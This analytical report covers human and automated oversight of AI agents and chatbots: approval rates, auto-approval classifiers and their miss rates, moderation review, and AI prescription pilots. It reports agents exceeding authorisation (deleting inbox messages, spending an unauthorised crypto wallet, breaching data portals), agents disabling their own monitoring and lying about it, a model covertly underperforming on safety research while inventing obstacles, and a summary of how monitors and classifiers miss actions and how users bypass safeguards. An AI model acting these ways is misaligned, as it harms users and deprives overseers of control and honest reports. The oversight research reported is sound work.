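Experts are also needed to check whether a detector still works. Minnei and colleagues devised a score for how many of a classifier's features still point to the same class as they did in training. The score's correlation with the classifier's F1 was 0.58 on Android apps and 0.72 on Windows files. But calculating it requires correct labels for the new files. A firm that retrains on automatic labels therefore needs people to label a sample of recent files independently. Otherwise, it will be checking the detector against labels that contain the detector's own mistakes.

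## Human approval of actions by AI agents

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says a developer might have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Each decision covers a single case, like an antivirus analyst's verdict on one file, but the developer usually isn't a security specialist.

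### What the user has to judge

An approval request shows the command the agent proposes to run. The user can approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop requesting approval for commands of that kind.

A user who understands a command may still not notice that it differs from what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and tried to delete them. But the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. To catch this, the user would have to notice that the command would delete branches on the server and check whether that was what they had meant.

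Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits the files and network connections it can use. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex requests approval when it needs to go beyond those limits.

Other agents click and type on web pages. Their users often see the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

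### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's first post on auto mode, and 97% according to the one from August 2026. These figures don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. To find out how well people review commands, researchers have to show them some that are known to be dangerous.

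Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automatic approver. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
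| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added very little. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only six, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

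Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, although people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers' own projects were not at risk, and developers protecting their own database might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

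People look more closely at some other decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans before answering. The figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

### From approving to interrupting

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

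Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent next stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This may be true, but most interruptions seem to concern the quality or speed of the work. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Somebody also has to be watching to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can follow, but in early 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

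The agent also has to stop when a person interrupts it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to. A written instruction to ask first is a much weaker safeguard than software that blocks the action until someone approves it.

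Many users write rules to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Some rules allowed any command. Many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

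### How automatic approvers work

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the files.
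3. A classifier built on a language model judges everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Bono's trial suggests that it would make sense to hide them from human reviewers too.

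The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But in a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed with both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

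In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed its benefits.

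When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. A person has to decide only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Unlike IBM's distress signal, this alarm depends on the classifier's own blocks, so a dangerous action that the classifier approves does not alert anyone.

OpenAI took a similar approach in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox. Previously, users had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving Codex full access. Claw Times reports that in OpenAI's internal use the reviewing agent approved 99.1% of requests, and that Codex found a safer alternative after more than half of the rejections. The reviewing agent approved a larger share of requests than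 Claude Code's users do, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate.

### How much automatic approvers miss

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses varies widely between tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate from a stress test on 128 server-administration tasks with ambiguous permissions.

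| Dangerous actions tested | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send data out (1,000) | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers (1,053) | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (52) | 17% |
| Ambiguous server-administration tasks (128 scenarios) | 81% |

Across the tests, auto mode did well when the command was clearly dangerous and badly when the danger depended on what the user had permitted. This fits Anthropic's explanation of the misses, although the tests used different versions of auto mode. In the last test, many risky changes also never reached the classifier, so improving it would not catch them. The agent made these changes by editing files in the project folder, which the second tier always allows.

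Another test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it used Auto-review. The reviewing agent may not account for the whole difference, since Codex also keeps its sandbox limits in that mode. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

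Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people working on riskier systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

### A controlled comparison of three permission systems

Yan compared approval methods in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan calls this overreach.

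The first group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Method | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
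|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model approves or asks | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model in the second group sent every case of overreach to a person, but users approved 46% of these cases. They had about 12 seconds for each request, compared with eight in the first group, but the extra time did not make them stricter. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so the result does not rule out a benefit over a full working day.

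Standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, although Yan did not test this. Yan recruited some of this group later than the other participants, so the assignment was not fully random.

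Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers, who caught one dangerous command in seven. The requests in Yan's study described each action in ordinary language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas the testers had to interpret commands. Overreach made up 39% of the actions Yan's participants saw, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. No study has separated the effects of these two differences, but they suggest that designers could describe an action's consequences in plain words and ask less often about harmless actions.

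### Where people were in recent incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most took place in May or June, and the company took months to find or publish them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In one case, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. If a grader rewards a successful break-in during training, the model becomes more likely to try another.

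In another case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay for something it needed. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September. If every payment had required human approval, a person would have decided whether the model could use the money before any was spent.

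Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that revealed delays and worries among officials in Canberra.

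People examined a warning before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. If the staff on call did not know this, they were treating a pattern of behaviour as a single odd event.

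None of these incidents happened because a user hastily approved a command. In the first three, nobody noticed in time, but before the Hugging Face breach, people noticed and did not act. More approval requests might have stopped the payment, but OpenAI also needed faster auditing and someone with the authority and information to halt a run. It has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

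### Reviewing selected actions

Antivirus laboratories send people only the files that software cannot classify, and the figures for agents support doing the same with their actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the error rates in Anthropic's first post, auto mode would block eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 48, one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand if the person reviewed all 10,000. At the testers' rate, a person reviewing all 10,000 would stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions.

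Companies already review finished code in this way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and proposes automated review as one of several safeguards. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and released more than 331,000. The released changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But the system selects changes according to risk, so people presumably reviewed the riskier ones. The lower rate shows that Meta can identify safe changes, but it is little evidence of whether software reviews code better than people do.

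Selection can also create blind spots like those Beaugnon and colleagues found. The risky file edits in the stress test are one example. A company could look for others by having someone read a random sample of the actions that auto mode allowed.

### Containing and reversing mistakes

An agent's mistake can affect any system the agent can access. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands. Even if it had missed them, an agent without access to those systems could not have done such damage.

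Limited access therefore protects users when both the person and the classifier are wrong. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, but Claude tried to create a role with full administrative control. If Anthropic's software had allowed this, any later mistake in that session could have done more harm.

AI companies can also use staged release for the agents themselves. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI first gave a long-running model to a limited group inside the company. When the model took actions users had not authorised, OpenAI halted access, added tests based on the failures and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then restored restricted access. The reason for starting small is the same as for antivirus signatures, since a faulty agent or approver can also reach every customer.

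A company could probably require human approval for most actions it cannot undo, because such actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a person spent a minute on each of those roughly 8,000 actions, the work would take about 133 hours, compared with more than 16,000 hours for all of them. Claude classified the actions individually, so the estimate may miss harm that builds up over several steps.

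Some actions are easy to make reversible. Version control lets users undo edits to code, and a recycle bin lets them restore deleted files, much as antivirus software lets them restore quarantined ones. But nobody can recall data that an agent has sent to a stranger. Auto mode's classifier should therefore never approve sending code or passwords outside, and a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

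Being able to undo an action also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. OpenAI alerts developers to possible misbehaviour by agents built on its models, and the developers use an identifier in the alert to find the affected work in their own records. A developer who kept no records would not know what to repair.

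### How agent actions differ from files

An antivirus firm can protect millions of customers with one analyst's verdict by turning it into a signature or using it to retrain a classifier. When a user approves an AI agent's request to delete 14 particular branches of a code repository, the approval settles only that request. Users can turn their answers into rules, but narrow rules save little effort and broad ones let dangerous commands through.

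Refusals can be useful later. Some of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's test came from sessions where an employee had denied the action. An AI company that collects such cases, with users' consent, gets some of the benefit that antivirus firms get from labelled files.

Most malware is harmful on any computer, but whether an agent's action is harmful also often depends on the context. For example, uploading a company's code is routine if the store is the company's own private one, but a leak if it is public. In one case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A reviewer could not detect that mistake from the cancel command alone. Auto mode now checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, but only the user knows which job they meant.

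The agent may also be able to change the system that monitors it. Malware attacks antivirus software too, but security firms expect this and treat malware as hostile, whereas a company gives its agent access to its systems and sometimes the job of maintaining them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. A company should therefore keep the monitoring system outside the agent's control and use evidence other than the agent's report to check that it still works.

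### Reasons to keep asking

Yan's study provides the best evidence for frequent approvals, because people who decided every action blocked 20 percentage points more overreach than those who relied on their own rules. Supervision also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, which tested web pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But supervising took more mental effort, and people noticed less of the page outside the agent's chosen path.

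People also disagree about what an agent should do for them. In Yan's first group, 12 of 34 participants approved $12 of travel insurance that they had not requested, and 22 refused it. A classifier that gave everyone the same answer would have acted against the wishes of at least 12 of them. Asking lets each person decide, and it leaves a record of who agreed to the purchase.

A record that a person approved an action supports accountability only if that person had a real chance to judge it. If a developer approves a dangerous command after dozens of routine requests that day, blaming the developer doesn't make the next mistake less likely. Users' own impressions are a poor guide to how much control they had. Participants in Yan's study reported high control under all three methods, including the one that blocked the least.

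Approvals are probably most useful when the agent or the setting is new. Reviewing actions shows a beginner what the agent does, and a classifier has little information about which servers, accounts and colleagues matter in an unfamiliar organisation. Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

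A company that keeps frequent approvals can also make them easier to answer well. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. A request to delete branches could then show that the user asked for a clean-up, that the deletion would affect colleagues' work on the shared server, and whether anyone could restore the branches.

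## Human review of AI outputs

A user may read a chatbot's answer before anyone else can check it. Software can block some answers as the model writes them, but human reviewers mostly read conversations afterwards, and they see only a small share. AI companies therefore have to choose which cases people examine, as antivirus firms do.

### How companies screen conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles conversations that may involve violence:

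1. Automated systems look for signs that a user has broken the rules. They include classifiers, language models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.
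3. A smaller number of cases, which may involve serious harm outside the chat, get a longer investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI closes the account if the offence is serious enough. It notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal against a ban.

The first two steps closely resemble those of an antivirus laboratory. Hash matching works like signature matching, and classifiers handle whatever nobody has catalogued. But an antivirus analyst judges a file, while these reviewers have to judge what a person intends to do.

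Anthropic's screening also uses AI to review AI. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the classifiers as versions of Claude that engineers have instructed or further trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once while a conversation continues.

A company can also use light classifiers to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to better ones that need more computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system, which refused 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 requests in a million. Most of those were presumably false refusals, meaning the requests were harmless. The figure covers one set of safeguards, so it does not show how often Claude refuses harmless requests overall.

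### What the published figures count

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of that year. In the first half of 2026, according to its Transparency Hub, it banned 11.4 million and received 398,000 appeals. It reversed 42,000 of those bans.

About 10.6% of the appeals therefore succeeded, up from 3.3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. The increase could mean that more of the bans were mistaken, or that Anthropic had become more willing to reverse them. Neither percentage measures how often bans are mistaken, because most banned users never appeal. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, so many of these bans may have had nothing to do with what the users wrote.

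Neither Anthropic's hub nor OpenAI's account of its process gives the number of reviewers. Doctor Web's five minutes for a quick verdict on a file gives a rough idea of how many Anthropic would need:

- **Every ban:** 11.4 million in 181 days is about 63,000 a day, which would take 5,250 hours, or 656 people working eight hours.
- **Every appeal:** 398,000 in 181 days is about 2,200 a day, which would take 183 hours, or 23 people.

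Software probably decides most of the bans, and a fairly small team could review the appeals. Anthropic does not disclose whether people review every appeal.

Both companies publish more detail on child sexual abuse material, which they report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 84% came from hash matching and 13% from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597 reports for the same period. OpenAI says several reports can concern the same user or image, so this is not a count of offenders.

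According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, among other figures. These reports cover only part of each company's service, and their counts need careful reading. For example, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions and that OpenAI records warnings under "suspension".

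Even fewer figures are available for the rarest and most serious decision, referral to law enforcement. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many conversations it had screened, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to particular measurements.

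### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Over several days in June 2025 she had described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot, and an automated system flagged the account. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees then debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

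The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police, according to a letter that OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to a Canadian minister on 26 February. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken the rules but that the case did not warrant a referral. A referral required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, as The Republic reported, and OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

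The detection therefore worked, and people looked at the case. The disputed decision came afterwards, as it did with the alert before the Hugging Face breach. The case also resembles Microsoft's handling of the Bad Rabbit ransomware, which at first scored below the threshold for blocking. But Microsoft's sandbox soon produced more evidence, and the service corrected its verdict within minutes. OpenAI had closed the user's account, so the company could learn nothing more from it. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. The company found that account only after the police had named her.

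OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so reviewers can now refer a case even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use.

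It is unclear whether the looser criteria came before the shooting. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", and Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer.

Who made the decision in 2025 is also disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints by people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this and said the investigators and the legal department report to him. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, according to Fortune (2026).

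Nobody can say whether a referral from OpenAI would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral might have changed how they assessed her or added little to what they knew.

The looser threshold will also produce more mistaken referrals to the police. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 accounts, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict threshold, they refer five of the ten and 0.1% of the others. Under a looser threshold, they refer eight of the ten and 2% of the others. They refer three more attackers, but the number of harmless people they refer rises from about ten to about 200. OpenAI had given the distress of unnecessary police involvement as one reason for caution.

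Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, according to a news report that Rijo cites. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not see what he was responding to, which would make it harder to tell whether the conversation was fiction or a joke.

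The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, writes that meeting or missing a company's own threshold does not settle whether it had a legal duty to report. The lawyer also describes an awkward incentive not to screen conversations, since a company that does may carry more responsibility than one that never looks. The lawyer recommends that companies decide in advance who makes reporting decisions and on what criteria, and keep tamper-proof records of the reasoning.

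### No second opinion arrives later

Antivirus firms learn about many of their mistakes from other firms. When other products flag a program that a firm had wrongly cleared, the firm can correct the label and retrain its classifier.

Chatbot conversations are private, so no other company examines the same text and publishes a verdict. The closest equivalent to that outside review is the shared database of known child abuse images, which works because copies of the same image turn up on many services. A conversation about a planned attack will probably never appear on another service.

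Appeals provide some labels, but they correct only false positives, such as mistaken account bans, because a user whose dangerous conversation went unnoticed has no reason to complain. The company that made the first decision also decides the appeal. A classifier retrained mainly on successful appeals would get more lenient, and those labels would not show whether it had started missing more harmful conversations.

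User reports could reveal missed harm, if people send them and companies act on them. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, submitted 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers from the account of a fictitious 13-year-old. OpenAI replied to one within two weeks, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have used the other reports without replying. Its *Transparency & content moderation* page promises to tell people about enforcement only "as appropriate".

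Real events are the most reliable evidence, but they are rare and can come very late. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the label came after eight months, by which time eight people had died. Events also give a one-sided record, because if police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the person may never have intended to carry it out. An antivirus analyst can run a doubtful file in a sandbox to see what it does, but there is no safe way to find out what a person would have done.

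A company could create some of the missing labels itself by giving outside experts a random sample of its decisions, including conversations the classifier had cleared, without telling them the first verdict. How often the experts agreed with one another would at least show how consistent such judgements are. But they would have to read private conversations that nothing had flagged, many of them about health or relationships. An antivirus firm that samples cleared files intrudes much less, because most of those files are ordinary programs.

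Regulators may obtain better evidence, but a published error rate will still depend on who decided which verdicts were wrong. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, which puts it under the Digital Services Act's strictest obligations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about what this involves to remain open for months.

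### Utah's plan to withdraw the doctor

Prescriptions are easier to review than threats, because a doctor can examine the same information as the AI and judge the result. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

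For the first 100 patients, a doctor who notices a mistake can stop it from reaching the patient. From the 101st patient on, the doctor is auditing and can only tell the patient to stop using the treatment. That is probably acceptable for most acne creams, since using the wrong one for a few days seldom does lasting damage.

The counts themselves can exclude only fairly high error rates. If the AI makes errors in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

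*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Cases checked, no errors found | Error rate not excluded | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 patient in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |

If the physician checks 100 patients and finds no errors, the AI could still be giving the wrong treatment to as many as three in every 100. One error among the 100 would raise that limit to 4.7%. To lower it to one in 1,000, the physician would have to check about 3,000 patients and find no errors.

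The calculation also assumes that the doctor notices every error. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted nearly half of the agent's false "harmless" verdicts. If the doctor notices only half of the AI's mistakes, the AI could have an error rate of about 6% and the doctor might still see no errors in 100 cases. The doctor could reduce this problem by choosing a treatment before looking at the AI's choice.

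A problem with one kind of patient may also go unnoticed in a good overall record. For instance, if only ten of the first 100 patients are pregnant, correct prescriptions for all ten are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26% in that group. A fixed number of patients from each important group would be more informative than the first 100 to sign up.

Another Utah pilot does something similar for classes of drug. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class, after which reviewers check about 10% at random. A good record with allergy tablets therefore can't make up for mistakes with blood pressure medicine. But at a 10% sampling rate, a new fault would have to affect 22 patients to have a 90% chance of appearing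 in the sample.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about their concerns with the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the programme. By October the state had added three more pilots. One is for the acne prescriptions, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists the other two, for refills and pelvic floor therapy plans.

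The acne pilot has limits besides the physician's review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the day the service opens and is not a state endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law the agreement does not waive. The short list of drugs probably improves safety more than the first 100 approvals, because it limits the harm from mistakes that nobody notices.

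### When the model changes

Evidence from the first 500 patients applies to the version of the AI that treated them. If the company then switches to a newer model or rewrites the AI's instructions, the new version may make different mistakes while a physician is checking only a sample.

Suppose the service treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them. An update raises the error rate to 2%. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so the physician will find the first one after about three weeks on average. By then around 12 patients will have received the wrong treatment, and the physician, having seen only one error, may reasonably take it for an isolated slip.

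Antivirus firms have a similar problem when malware changes after they have trained a classifier. An AI company has an advantage because it knows when it updates its own system. It could run each new version on old cases before release, then return to full review for the first 100 patients afterward. These checks would not help if the mix of patients changed instead, for example because an advertising campaign attracted people with more severe acne.

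Users change their behaviour too. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a journalist who obtained some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. A classifier trained on blunt requests may miss people who have learned to phrase them differently. Malware developers learn in much the same way when they test their code against VirusTotal, but they need a service separate from the product they are trying to evade.

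### When an AI reviews another AI's work

A language model can read every conversation, which no team of people could do. But if the reviewing model resembles the one it reviews, the two may fail on the same cases. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers because it did not recognise the danger. A reviewer that catches 90% of such answers would miss 100. If the reviewer also fails to recognise the danger in 400 of them and catches 90% of the rest, it would miss 460.

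Anthropic's use of Claude models to screen Claude carries the risk that both will make the same errors. Extra training for particular violations may reduce this risk, as may using several classifiers. The published figures do not show by how much, because they leave out the errors that the two kinds of model share. Antivirus products that copied each other's verdicts had the same weakness, so a second flag was weaker evidence than it seemed.

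A person's errors are more likely to differ from the model's, but only if that person can judge the work. A dermatologist can assess an acne prescription in a minute or two, but someone reviewing a long piece of unfamiliar code may see that it looks professional without knowing whether it is right. The security analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study often reached the right verdict without identifying the cause of the alarm, so even specialists can approve work they do not fully understand. In such cases, testing the output may work better than reading it.

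Reviewers cannot detect some faults from any single output. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Employees had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research.

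OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this drop in performance. A reviewer who read one of the weaker results would have seen a failed attempt at a hard problem, which is common and not suspicious. Researchers found the drop only by comparing many attempts at the same work under two descriptions. It was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI acknowledged that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

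Antivirus laboratories face a similar problem with malware that detects a sandbox and does nothing there. Analysts can suspect a program that stays inactive for no apparent reason. An AI that delivers plausible but poor work gives no such clue, so a company has to plant tasks for which it already knows what result is achievable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two descriptions, so a company would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

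### What Article 14 requires

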